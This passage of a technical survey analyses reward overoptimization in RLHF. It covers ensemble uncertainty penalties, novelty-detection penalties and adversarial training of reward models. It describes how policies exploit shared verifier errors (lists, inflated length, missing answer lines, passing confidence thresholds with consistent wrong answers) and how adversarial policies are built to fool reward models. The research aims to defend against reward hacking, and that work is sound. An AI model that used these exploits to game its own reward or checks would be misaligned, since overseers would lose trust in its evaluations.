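The policies in those runs changed without adapting to the controller, because they got no reward for passing the confidence threshold. A policy rewarded for passing could learn to give the same wrong answer in all five samples, which would count as full confidence. The sequential guarantee doesn't cover this, because it assumes a threshold that is safe now will stay safe until the controller next discards its certificates and restarts. Khosravi and Huo estimate that each restart takes about 100 to 400 rounds. For hard arguments, each of those rounds would need a correct verdict from someone other than the verifier.

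## Experiments that optimize against an ensemble with an uncertainty penalty

On fixed data, disagreement among ensemble members was only a weak sign of error. To test whether disagreement is still useful during optimization, several groups subtracted an uncertainty penalty from the ensemble's score and optimized a policy against the result. The penalty works fairly well against errors that only some members make, but not against errors that all of them share.

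### Three rules for combining scores

Let $r_1, \dots, r_k$ be the scores that the $k$ members of an ensemble give an answer, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. In symbols, the plain mean and the two cautious rules described earlier are

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \mu, \qquad R_{\text{min}} = \min_i r_i, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = \mu - \lambda\sigma^2.$$

The mean rule ignores disagreement, so, as Coste and colleagues point out, one member that badly overrates an answer can raise the average enough for a policy to exploit the error. The minimum rule prevents this as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the answer. It has no parameter to tune, but it can be too cautious. The variance rule is a compromise, with $\lambda$ setting how heavily it penalizes disagreement.

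The minimum is meaningful only if the members share a zero point. Otherwise, a member that scored every answer five points lower than the others would set the minimum every time. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this with the same kind of training term as *RewardUQ*.

### One formula for all three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who wants to make an answer's score as low as possible. For an ensemble, the adversary does this by changing the weight $q_i$ that each member gets. The weights start out equal, at $1/k$, and the adversary pays $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the new weights and the equal ones. The answer's score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

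$$\tilde r = \min_q \Big[ \sum_i q_i r_i + \beta \sum_i q_i \log (k q_i) \Big].$$

Setting the derivative to zero, with weights that sum to 1, gives

$$q_i = \frac{e^{-r_i/\beta}}{kC}, \qquad C = \frac{1}{k}\sum_j e^{-r_j/\beta}.$$

The adversary therefore puts most weight on the members that score the answer lowest. Taking logarithms, $\log(kq_i) = -r_i/\beta - \log C$. When this goes back into the first expression, the scores cancel and only the constant remains:

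$$\tilde r = -\beta \log C = -\beta \log E\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

If $\beta$ is very large, changing the weights costs too much, and the formula tends to the mean. If $\beta$ is very small, the lowest score dominates the sum, and the formula tends to the minimum. For a fairly large $\beta$, the approximation $e^{-r/\beta} \approx 1 - r/\beta + r^2/(2\beta^2)$ leads to

$$\tilde r \approx \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta},$$

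which is the variance rule with $\lambda = 1/(2\beta)$. This is exact if the plausible scores follow a normal distribution.

The letter $\beta$ also stands for the strength of the KL penalty on the policy. Hahami and colleagues set the two equal for simplicity, so that $\lambda$ no longer needs tuning, but note that the two have different roles and need not match. With the KL penalty of 0.01 that Coste and colleagues used in their best runs, equal values would imply $\lambda = 50$, far above the $\lambda = 0.5$ that gave their best results in best-of-n sampling. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely tuned $\lambda$ may make up for badly calibrated uncertainty. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test the tied value in training.

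Uncertainty alone is no reason to lower a score. Hahami and colleagues show that a standard Bayesian treatment, which averages over the possible rewards, gives $+\beta \log E[e^{r/\beta}]$. This formula raises the score of an uncertain answer. Lowering the score instead is a precaution against a policy that exploits the verifier's mistakes.

### A disputed answer and a shared error

In an invented example, five reward models score three answers. Four give answer A a high score and one gives it a low score. All five give answer B a moderately high score. Answer C is wrong, but all five make the same error and score it too high.

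| Answer | Scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance | Formula with $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 1.8, 2.2, 1.9, −1.0 | 1.38 | −1.0 | 0.66 | 0.42 |
| B | 1.2, 1.3, 1.1, 1.2, 1.2 | 1.20 | 1.1 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| C | 2.1, 2.2, 2.0, 2.1, 2.1 | 2.10 | 2.0 | 2.10 | 2.10 |

The mean ranks A above B, and every other column ranks B above A. Under the exact formula, the adversary raises the dissenting member's weight from 20% to 83%. However, the penalty puts B above A only when $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.13. With $\lambda = 0.1$, A still beats B by 1.24 to 1.20.

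C wins under every rule, whatever the values of $\lambda$ and $\beta$. C and B have the same variance, so the penalty lowers both scores equally. A more cautious rule wouldn't help either, because C's lowest score is higher than B's highest.

The variance rule has its own problems. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exact formula gives A a score of −0.84, close to its minimum of −1.0, but the second-order version gives −5.79, far below what any member gave it. Hahami and colleagues point out this flaw but still recommend the second-order version for small ensembles, because a handful of scores is too few to estimate the finer shape of the distribution well. Even the variance is hard to estimate, with a typical error of about 71% of the true value for five members and normally distributed scores. Some answers will therefore look undisputed only because the five models happen to agree on them, and training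 can find those answers and exploit them.

The variance rule also penalizes disagreement in both directions. Suppose four members give an answer 1.2 and the fifth gives it 5.0. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the answer's score is 0.80, so it loses to an answer that gets 1.2 from every member, even though no member scores that second answer higher. The exact formula with $\beta = 1$ gives the first answer 1.42, so it wins. If the fifth member was the only one to correctly score an unusually good answer, the variance rule would train the policy to avoid such answers.

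### Results with a simulated ground truth

Coste and colleagues tested the three rules in a simulation based on one by Gao and colleagues. As the ground truth, they used a reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences. They used it to label pairs of answers to 46,000 instructions, then trained proxy reward models with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters on these labels. They also ran a version with a random 25% of the labels flipped, because human annotators typically agree with each other only 60% to 75% of the time.

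Each ensemble had five members trained on the same data, differing only in their random seeds, which set the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples. Performance on held-out comparisons didn't predict which members a policy could exploit. The member with the worst validation loss did not suffer from overoptimization, while some with better losses did.

For best-of-n sampling, Coste and colleagues used values of n up to 12,500, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 8.4. With the 44-million-parameter reward models, the minimum and variance rules showed no overoptimization, with or without label noise. The mean rule overoptimized when the labels were noisy. Ensembles achieved a final true score about 30% higher than single reward models with clean labels, and about 75% higher with noisy ones.

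In reinforcement learning, the minimum and variance rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing quality. With a single reward model, eliminating overoptimization required a KL penalty of 0.2, which restricted the policy so much that quality fell. The ensembles' results remained stable in a longer run of 10,000 steps.

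Win rates are easier to interpret than percentage gains when a score has no natural zero. The table covers the version with 25% label noise and gives the share of prompts for which the ground-truth model scored the answer optimized against the ensemble higher than the one optimized against a single reward model.

| Proxy size | Method | Mean rule | Variance rule, $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
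| 7 million | Best-of-12,500 | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| 7 million | Reinforcement learning | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| 1.3 billion | Best-of-12,500 | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| 1.3 billion | Reinforcement learning | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Plain averaging produced most of the improvement with best-of-n, and the penalty added only a few points. With reinforcement learning, the penalty added seven or eight points, and averaging the smallest reward models was hardly better than using one. Results varied by about three points among single reward models, so small differences mean little. The penalty plausibly matters more with reinforcement learning because it can produce many answers that the reward models disagree on, whereas best-of-n can only choose among answers that the original policy writes.

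Measurements of the disagreement support this explanation. During reinforcement learning with the mean rule, the variance among the members grew to almost three times its initial value with clean labels and about two and a half times with noisy ones. With noisy labels and a variance penalty of $\lambda = 0.1$, it grew by only about 20%. The penalty therefore kept the policy among answers on which the members agreed, as intended.

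Agreement among the reward models did not guarantee that an answer was true. On one of the paper's sample questions, about the closest airport to Seattle, the policy trained on a single reward model named the right airport but kept repeating that it was a major hub. The policy trained with the variance rule was less repetitive but put the airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. One example is weak evidence, and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy gets many facts wrong. But if none of the reward models checks distances, a false distance should not make their scores differ.

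### Human preferences and separate pretraining

Gleave and Irving suspected that ensemble members were too similar because they came from one pretrained model. To test this, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The five models of each size differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting parameters and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size.

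The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that stay faithful to the source. In the first two tasks, the reward models learned from human preferences, and in the third they learned from labelled examples of whether one text follows from another.

The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on held-out data. At the largest size, their average accuracy on the Reddit summaries was 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Their scores differed more once a policy or a selection step optimized against one of them. When a model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored the winner 2.21 points higher than an average summary. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model scored the winner 1.96 points higher, and models with different pretraining scored it 1.68 points higher. About a quarter of the apparent improvement was therefore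 absent from the scores of models from a different pretraining run. Models that shared a pretraining run missed about half of this exaggeration, which makes them less useful as a check on each other.

Eisenstein and colleagues next built ensembles of five reward models, fine-tuned either from five separately pretrained models or from one pretrained model with five seeds. Reward models of 3 billion parameters picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, and the table shows how often a larger reward model scored that pick higher than an ordinary summary from the policy. The penalty here is one standard deviation, not a multiple of the variance.

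| Reward model | Mean | Mean − standard deviation | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 89.5% | 88.3% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% | 87.2% | 86.8% |
| Single model | 85.3% | | |

Pretraining the ensemble members separately helped more than any choice of rule for combining their scores. The cautious rules did slightly worse than the plain mean, except on Reddit summaries at the smallest size, where they did slightly better. Most of the benefit came from averaging over different models rather than from reacting to their disagreement, so the evidence for abstention is weaker than the evidence for ensembles.

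The failures were clearer in reinforcement learning. Eisenstein and colleagues lowered the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01 on the Reddit task, using the smallest reward models. When the policy trained on a single reward model, the larger model's average score for its summaries fell from −0.46 to −1.78. With five separately pretrained models and the standard-deviation penalty, the score fell from −0.25 to −0.96. The ensemble did better at both settings, but its policy still got worse when the lower KL penalty let it move further from its starting model.

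With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the same change raised the larger model's score. But the larger model was trained on the same human preferences as the ensemble and might have shared its errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used a language model that was not trained on those preferences to compare the outputs. This comparison found more cases in which further optimization made the outputs worse, so a judge trained on the same data as the ensemble can miss some of the damage.

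### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues read the trained policies' outputs and identified five behaviors that the ensembles failed to prevent. One was answering with lists. About 8% of the assistant answers in the human preference data were lists, and lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists, as were about half of the answers from policies trained on three of the ensemble's members individually.

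Reddit summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest passage copied from the post. People had slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying, and training greatly exaggerated both preferences. News summaries instead became shorter and included fewer numbers, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to contradict its source.

These ensembles had separately pretrained members, the most diverse kind in the study, but averaged their members' scores without an uncertainty penalty, so the experiment doesn't directly show how well a penalty would have worked. A penalty might have reduced the lists if the two members whose policies wrote fewer lists also gave lists lower scores. It would probably have reduced length less, because the policies trained on individual members all wrote much longer summaries. These cases resemble answer C in the example.

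Such agreement is unsurprising, because the members of these ensembles shared an architecture, a source of pretraining text and the same preference data. A new seed changes how a model fits the data but not the data. If every member learns the same bias from the data, adding members only makes the ensemble more certain of it.

### Why the two studies disagree

Coste and colleagues concluded that combining an uncertainty penalty with a small KL penalty prevents overoptimization, while Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles only reduce it. They disagree mostly about what counts as an error. Both found that an ensemble beats a single reward model, and that reinforcement learning could still overoptimize against an ensemble when the KL penalty was weak enough.

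In the simulation, the large reward model's scores are correct by definition. If it scores long answers higher, long answers count as better, and proxies that learn this from its labels make no error. The test therefore can't detect bias in the labels, only the errors that proxies make in imitating the large model. These errors are more likely than label bias to differ from one random seed to the next. The flipped labels add only random errors, which are less harmful than the consistent errors that human raters may make.

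Coste and colleagues used an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, which Eisenstein and colleagues found to be the weaker kind. If even that kind prevented overoptimization in the simulation, the simulation was probably an easier test than human preferences.

The training runs differed too. Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each strength of the KL penalty, for 20,000 steps, until it had roughly stopped improving, while Coste and colleagues mostly tracked policies over the course of 3,000 steps. Eisenstein and colleagues object that a policy partway through training may not yet have found the highest-scoring answers at its distance from the starting point. Coste and colleagues' 10,000-step run partly addresses this objection, but only for their own simulated ground truth.

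The human-preference experiments are more relevant to verifying arguments, because their labels can contain errors that raters share. But none of these experiments tested arguments with a hidden flaw, and all of the reward models were small by current standards.

### Agreement far from the training data

Shared labels are only part of the explanation. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary, where it is hard to tell which answer is better, but underestimate it for inputs far from the training data. A policy can move its outputs into a region where all the members extrapolate wrongly in the same way.

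A simple invented model shows how this can happen. Let $x$ be the length of an answer, and suppose that the training answers have lengths between 1 and 3. Longer answers in this range are slightly better, and five reward models learn to award 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points per unit of length. Beyond a length of 3, extra length adds nothing of value, but no training example shows this. The three rules, together with the standard-deviation version that Eisenstein and colleagues used, give

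$$R_{\text{mean}} = x, \qquad R_{\text{min}} = 0.8x, \qquad R_{\text{std}} \approx 0.86x, \qquad R_{\text{var}} = x - 0.02\lambda x^2.$$

The members disagree more as $x$ grows, but their average score grows too. Under the minimum and standard-deviation rules, a longer answer always scores higher, so the penalty never stops the policy from lengthening its answers. The variance rule eventually does, because the variance grows with the square of the length. The highest-scoring length is 50 with $\lambda = 0.5$ and 250 with $\lambda = 0.1$, both far outside the range of the training data.

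An ensemble that measures disagreement in predicted preferences instead of scores can fail to detect the problem. For example, the five models score an answer of length 20 between 15.2 and 22.8 points higher than an answer of length 1, even though the longer answer is nearly seven times as long as any in their training data. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, each model then assigns a probability of more than 99.999% that people would prefer the longer answer, so the predicted preferences show almost no disagreement.

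The problem remains whenever the ensemble members agree on the direction of an effect and differ only in its size, even though real reward models aren't linear in length and their scores may level off. Eisenstein and colleagues expect the same weakness in other methods that ignore distance from the training data, including Monte Carlo dropout. They recommend methods that measure this distance explicitly, which would turn the penalty into a form of novelty detection.

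### Cheaper and more diverse ensembles

Pretraining several language models is too expensive for most developers, so others have looked for cheaper ways to make an ensemble diverse. *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes an ensemble of five members that share one model, each with its own low-rank adapter. Adapters trained in the ordinary way were too similar. Their disagreement rose quickly early in reinforcement learning, but after that it did little to distinguish good answers from those of an overoptimized policy.

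To make the adapters differ, Zhai and colleagues stack part of each adapter's parameters into one large matrix. If the adapters are identical, this matrix has no more independent rows than a single adapter does. The training objective rewards a larger nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values, as a workable substitute for counting independent rows. The resulting ensemble's disagreement rose more gradually as the policy moved away from its starting point.

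A policy trained on the plain mean of the diverse ensemble still overoptimized heavily, but subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from the mean stopped this in their summarization task. However, as in Coste and colleagues' experiments, a larger reward model both supplied the labels and judged the results. Zhai and colleagues warn that the penalty may be too conservative about good answers that differ only slightly from the training data.

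They also explain why a KL penalty can't replace the uncertainty penalty. The KL penalty doesn't depend on whether the reward model can judge an answer. If training has made a bad answer less probable but the policy still produces it, the logarithm in the penalty is negative, so the policy receives a small bonus for that answer. If the reward model also overrates the answer, nothing in the usual objective counteracts the error, but an uncertainty penalty could.

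*Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) trained three linear scoring heads on a single shared language model and used the minimum of their scores. In reinforcement learning, this performed about as well as three separate reward models, with much less memory and training time. The separate models also started from the same pretrained model, so the result may mean that they were not very diverse either. The test used a simulated ground truth, so it could not reveal errors in the labels.

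*UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) keeps the diversity of an ensemble but drops the uncertainty estimate. It copies parts of a language model into eight "experts", one of which is always active while a router chooses among the others for each piece of text. It trains this model on preferences, then merges the experts into one ordinary reward model by taking a weighted average of their parameters. In reinforcement learning with a 1.1-billion-parameter base model, versions trained with four or six active routed experts generally reached higher true scores than four-member ensembles that used the mean, minimum or variance rule. The merged models' true scores still peaked and then declined, and the results depended heavily on the weight of the always-active expert.

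The evidence is limited. On three sets of human comparisons, the best merged version was right only 58% to 61% of the time (chance is 50%). A larger reward model, trained on the same preferences as the smaller ones, scored the training runs. If the result holds up, it counts against abstention as the best use of diverse models. A merged reward model returns one score, which leaves no disagreement to measure, so its advantage must come from making fewer exploitable errors rather than from recognizing them.

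### Using disagreement to find errors

Developers can also use disagreement to find where a reward model needs more training. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, first checked how well disagreement predicts quality. They trained two reward models with different seeds on labels from a larger one. The correlation between the two models' disagreement and true quality was −0.05 for ordinary answers from the policy and −0.70 for answers that an adversarial policy had produced to provoke disagreement. They conclude that an uncertainty penalty mostly adds noise for ordinary answers, and that large disagreement is much more informative than small disagreement.

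The adversarial policy learns by reinforcement learning to write answers that the target reward model likes and a second one dislikes. If $R_1$ is the target's score and $R_2$ the second model's, its reward is

$$R_{\text{adv}} = \begin{cases} R_1 - wR_2 & \text{if } R_1 > T, \\ R_1 - c & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $T$ is the target's average score for ordinary answers to the same prompt, and $c$ is large enough that scoring below $T$ is always worse than reaching it. The weight $w$ is usually greater than 1, because plain disagreement ($w = 1$) would treat an answer with scores of 5 and 3 the same as one with scores of 1 and −1. With $w = 2$, their adversarial rewards are −1 and 3, which pushes the policy toward answers that the second model scores low.

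In the simulated setting, Bukharin and colleagues generated four such answers for each of 128 prompts and kept the one with the most disagreement. On test prompts, the target scored every selected answer above average, while the ground-truth model scored each at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. Training a policy against the target for three times as long as was useful produced such answers only 1.3% of the time. The method also succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters. These models gave high scores to answers without punctuation and answers with random text in the middle.

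Bukharin and colleagues then added about 1,000 of these answers to the preference data, each marked as worse than an ordinary answer to the same prompt, and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies could train on the resulting reward models for three times as many steps before overoptimization set in. The procedure needs no new human labels, but it assumes that the second reward model is right. If an attack succeeds only 80% of the time, about one in five of the added pairs may have the wrong label.

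Rejectron takes fixed inputs and searches for a classifier that disagrees about them, whereas Bukharin and colleagues take two fixed reward models and search for inputs on which they disagree. Their search can find weaknesses before any policy exploits them, but it cannot find an error that both models share. In the earlier example, if the first member is the target, the fifth is the second model, and $w = 2$, the adversarial policy receives a reward of 4.0 for answer A and −2.1 for answer C, so training leads the search away from C.

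## Experiments that penalize unfamiliar answers

Disagreement among the members of an ensemble can't reveal a mistake that they all make. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore recommended measuring how far an answer lies from the training data. A penalty based on that distance needs only one reward model. It can lower the score of an unusual answer that every reward model would overrate, but it also lowers the scores of unusual answers that are correct.

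### How the caution method works

Some game-playing agents receive a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations, which encourages them to explore. To compute the bonus, a small network learns to predict the output of a second, fixed network in the situations the agent has already visited. Its predictions are worse in new situations, so a large error suggests that a situation is new. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, turn this bonus into a penalty, a method they call caution.

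1. Sample answers from the policy to a set of ordinary prompts. Nobody has to label these answers.
2. Run each answer through the reward model and record its internal features, the numbers that one of its middle layers produces.
3. Train a small network, the predictor, to produce the same features from the same text.
4. For each new answer, measure the squared distance between the predicted features and the actual ones.
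5. Subtract a multiple of this error from the reward model's score, and keep the answer with the highest result.

If $R$ is the reward model's score for answer $a$ to prompt $q$, $T$ its features and $P$ the prediction, the penalized score is

$$R(q,a) - \lambda\,\lVert P(q,a) - T(q,a)\rVert^2.$$

Ideally, the predictor would learn from the reward model's training texts. Yu and colleagues use the policy's own answers instead, so their penalty measures how far an answer is from what the policy usually writes, which may differ from what the reward model can judge reliably.

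A predictor that fits the features more closely isn't necessarily better at detecting unusual answers. The two most accurate predictors that Yu and colleagues tested had about half the error of the simpler ones but led to slightly worse selections. The researchers explain that such a predictor also does well on unusual answers, so its error no longer reveals them.

### Results with up to 512 samples

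The policy was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. Yu and colleagues trained the predictor on up to 5,000 of the policy's answers to grade-school word problems from GSM8K. They then ran best-of-n with n up to 512 on new GSM8K problems, on MATH-500 (harder mathematics) and on BigBench-Hard (difficult reasoning tasks, many not mathematical). Each cell of the table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512. "Penalty alone" means picking the answer with the smallest prediction error, ignoring the reward model's score.

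| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. Yu and colleagues write that accuracy there improved steadily with n, but in their own figures it drops 1.5 points from its peak. On the two harder collections, the penalty alone gave better results than any use of the reward model's score.

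A detector that never judges correctness can beat a reward model partly because the reward model set a low standard. With n = 1 there is nothing to select, so all three methods have the same accuracy, which can't exceed the lowest peak in each row. A single answer from the policy, or one picked at random from the 512, is therefore right at most about 79.3% of the time on GSM8K, 11.5% on MATH-500 and 17.3% on BigBench-Hard. On BigBench-Hard, the most typical answer was right at least 4.8 points more often than a random one. The minimum gain is only one point on GSM8K and 0.4 points on MATH-500, where it is within the margin of error. Much of the advantage at n = 512 may therefore come from avoiding the reward model's bad choices, and little from finding correct answers that a random choice would miss.

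The penalty's effect depends heavily on the choice of features. In the original exploration technique, the fixed network has random parameters. Yu and colleagues tested that version on GSM8K with different weights on the penalty, where 0 means the reward model alone and 1 means the penalty alone. At their best weight, 0.8, the final accuracy was 81.0% with the reward model's features and 74.9% with random ones. With the penalty alone, it was 79.8% and 72.9%, respectively. Answers can be unusual in many ways unrelated to quality, and random features pick up all of them. The reward model's features leave out much of this variation, but they can also leave out whatever makes a new kind of misleading argument different.

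### Unfamiliar reasoning or a missing last line

The prompts required the policy to end with a line containing four hash signs and the final number. Yu and colleagues show a wrong answer that the reward model ranked first of 1,000. It was long and careful in tone but lacked this line, and the penalty dropped it to 996th. In another problem, a short correct answer with the required line rose from 976th to first. They suggest that the detector likely flagged the wrong answer because the line was missing, and they describe other highly scored answers with the same defect.

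Some answers may also have lost credit for format errors. Yu and colleagues remark that most answers to the easier problems contain the right number, though not always in the required format, and that the penalty at least filters out the badly formatted ones. Filtering them out would help only if the grader rejected badly formatted answers. The BigBench-Hard results also suggest that it did. Many of the benchmark's tasks are multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions, so guessing would score far above 1.7%, and above the policy's 17.3%. Answers that were in the wrong format, or that reached the length limit before their last line, would explain such low scores better than bad reasoning alone.

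If so, a short program that discards answers without the required line might have achieved much of the improvement. Yu and colleagues compared caution with three other ways of making best-of-n more conservative, but not with such a program. The detector found the defect without anyone describing it in advance, which is the main attraction of novelty detection. But a missing line is easy to detect, so the experiment gives little information about whether the detector would flag a well-formatted proof with a false step in the middle.

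### A theorem with favourable assumptions

Yu and colleagues also prove that caution helps in a simplified setting. Each answer is a list of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and both its true quality and its score are weighted sums of those numbers. The score equals the true quality plus a spurious part that depends only on unfamiliar directions, those in which the predictor had no training examples. Let $\rho$ be the standard deviation of the spurious part divided by that of the true quality. Ordinary best-of-n then achieves on average

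$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho^2}}$$

of the quality of the best sample, or 71% when the two standard deviations are equal. With a large enough penalty, the expected shortfall stays below a fixed limit as n grows. The quality of the best sample keeps growing, roughly as $\sqrt{2\log n}$, so the share that caution achieves approaches 100%.

The theorem's assumptions leave out the hardest cases. The reward model makes no errors on familiar features, so it never overrates a wrong argument written in a familiar style. True quality depends only on familiar features, so an unusual feature never makes an answer better. The theorem also uses a predictor with random target features, the version that did poorly in the experiment. And it doesn't explain why accuracy falls, because in this setting ordinary best-of-n never gets worse as n grows and only falls further behind the best sample.

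### When the typical answer is wrong

Selecting typical answers can't help much if the policy is usually wrong. Suppose it solves a hard problem in one attempt out of 100. Then 512 samples will contain at least one correct answer 99.4% of the time, and a perfect verifier would find it. If correct and incorrect answers look equally typical, picking the most typical one succeeds only 1% of the time. If most of the wrong answers make the same natural mistake, it may succeed even less often. Developers draw hundreds of samples mainly for problems where a good answer is rare.

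A correct answer can also lose because its method is unusual. Yu and colleagues rescale the scores and the prediction errors so that each has a standard deviation of 1, so at a weight of 0.8 the penalty counts four times as much as the score. If an answer's prediction error is one standard deviation above average, its score must be four standard deviations above average to tie with an answer that is average on both measures. With normally distributed scores, the best of 512 samples is typically only about three standard deviations above average. A correct proof with an unusual idea would therefore lose to a mediocre conventional one, even if the reward model gave it the highest score in the set.

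The published accuracies don't show how often the penalty replaced a right answer with a wrong one, because they are net figures. At n = 512, the penalty raised accuracy on GSM8K by 9.6 points. It could have corrected 9.6% of the selections and spoiled none, or corrected 15% and spoiled 5.4%. Counting the problems that the reward model alone got right and the penalized version got wrong would distinguish these cases. Even that count would probably understate the loss, since grade-school problems offer little room for unusual solutions.

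Best-of-n is also a mild test of the detector. With n = 512, the KL divergence is only about 5.2, and every candidate comes from the policy whose answers trained the predictor. A policy in reinforcement learning could learn to keep the prediction error low. For example, it would soon learn to write the required last line, which would then no longer separate good answers from bad ones. Retraining the predictor on the policy's new answers could make detection worse, because an exploit that has become common would count as typical. If the developer leaves the predictor unchanged, the penalty discourages every change from how the policy originally answered, including improvements.

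### Penalizing unsupported tokens during training

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained policies with a novelty penalty on single tokens, the words or word fragments that a language model writes one at a time. Their reward model outputs the usual score and also predicts the next token in the answers it was trained on. If it gives a token almost no probability at some point in an answer, the token is unsupported there.

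The penalty works through the value function, which PPO uses to estimate how much reward will follow from a partly written answer. Let $s$ be the prompt and the text so far, $a$ the next token, $s'$ the text with that token added, and $\beta(a \mid s)$ the probability that the token would appear there in the reward model's training answers. The estimated value of writing $a$ is

$$Q(s,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) + \gamma\,E[Q(s',a')] & \text{if } \beta(a \mid s) > \epsilon, \\ Q_{\min} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

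Here $r$ is the immediate reward, $\gamma$ the discount on later rewards, $a'$ the token after $a$, $\epsilon$ a tiny threshold and $Q_{\min}$ the lowest possible value. An unsupported token therefore gets the lowest possible value, however highly the reward model scores the finished answer. Once the policy writes only supported tokens, the penalty no longer affects its estimates. Dai and colleagues prove that, with exact values and probabilities, training converges to the best policy that uses only supported tokens. Caution has no such threshold and subtracts at least a little from nearly every answer.

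The experiments used a simulated ground truth, as Coste and colleagues did. An 8-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and smaller reward models of three sizes, from 0.8 to 2.7 billion parameters, learned from them. The policy had 7 billion parameters. With the token penalty, the true score kept rising with the smaller model's score at all three sizes. Most of the alternatives overoptimized, including ensembles of four reward models under the minimum and variance rules. Under the older methods, the number of unsupported tokens per answer rose sharply as overoptimization began, while the token penalty kept it low. The token penalty also let the policy move further from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, than a KL penalty could safely allow.

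This is better evidence for novelty detection than the best-of-n results, because the policy had many training steps to find a way around the penalty. Dai and colleagues also measured how well novelty predicts the smaller reward model's errors. They paired answers from the training runs with the original policy's answers to the same prompts and checked how often the reward model's preference matched the ground truth. It matched on 75.9% of pairs whose answers contained only supported tokens and 58.1% of pairs with unsupported tokens, compared with 50% by chance.

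Unfamiliar answers were harder to judge, with an error rate of 42%, compared with 24% for familiar ones. But a verifier that abstained on every unfamiliar pair would discard 58 correct verdicts for every 42 errors it avoided, and it would still be wrong on 24% of the familiar pairs. Because the ground truth is simulated, the test also can't reveal errors in the labels.

The token test would often miss the flaw in an argument. In most proofs, "less than" and "greater than" are both plausible where an inequality sign belongs, so a wrong sign is as well supported as the right one. A false lemma in conventional wording may contain no unsupported token. Correct arguments can also fail the test by accident. If each token of a good 500-token answer had a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling below the threshold, 39% of such answers would contain at least one unsupported token. An original idea is likely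 to need several words that the training answers would rarely have used at that point.

### Discounting by two kinds of uncertainty

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, combines ensemble disagreement with disagreement among human raters. Let $\mu$ be the average value that an ensemble assigns to an action, $\sigma_m$ the standard deviation of its members' estimates and $\sigma_h$ the standard deviation of the raters' rewards. The agent picks the action with the highest

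$$J = \frac{\mu}{1 + \lambda(\alpha\sigma_m + \beta\sigma_h)},$$

where $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fixed weights. With the values in the experiments, the denominator is $1 + \sigma_m + \sigma_h$, so an action worth 10 falls to 4 when the two standard deviations add up to 1.5.

Unlike subtraction, division makes the agent prefer uncertain actions when $\mu$ is negative, because more uncertainty brings the score closer to zero. For example, an action worth −4 scores −2 when the standard deviations add up to 1. Singha proves that the score falls with uncertainty only for positive values. This rules out direct use with reward models trained on comparisons, because their scores have no natural zero, and adding a constant to all of them could change which answer scores highest after the division.

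Most of the tests used grids of 6 by 6 to 10 by 10 squares. The agent earned 10 points for reaching a goal and 4 for each visit to a trap that the true objective penalizes. In the smallest grid, an ordinary learning agent visited the trap about 16 times per episode. Discounting by ensemble disagreement alone reduced this to 4 visits, discounting by rater disagreement alone reduced it to 9, and using both reduced it to about zero. Computing the uncertainties without using them in the decision hardly helped.

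However, the raters were simulated, and one had five times as much noise on the traps as elsewhere, so their disagreement marked the squares the agent was supposed to avoid. Some of the figures also conflict. For the largest grid, one table gives 10 trap visits in the final 100 episodes and another gives 274, although both show a reduction of more than 90% against the ordinary agent. In the smallest grid, the discounted agent's average true return was −4.0, the score for wandering for all 40 steps without reaching the goal, but its observed return was 9.1, which would fit a direct walk to the goal.

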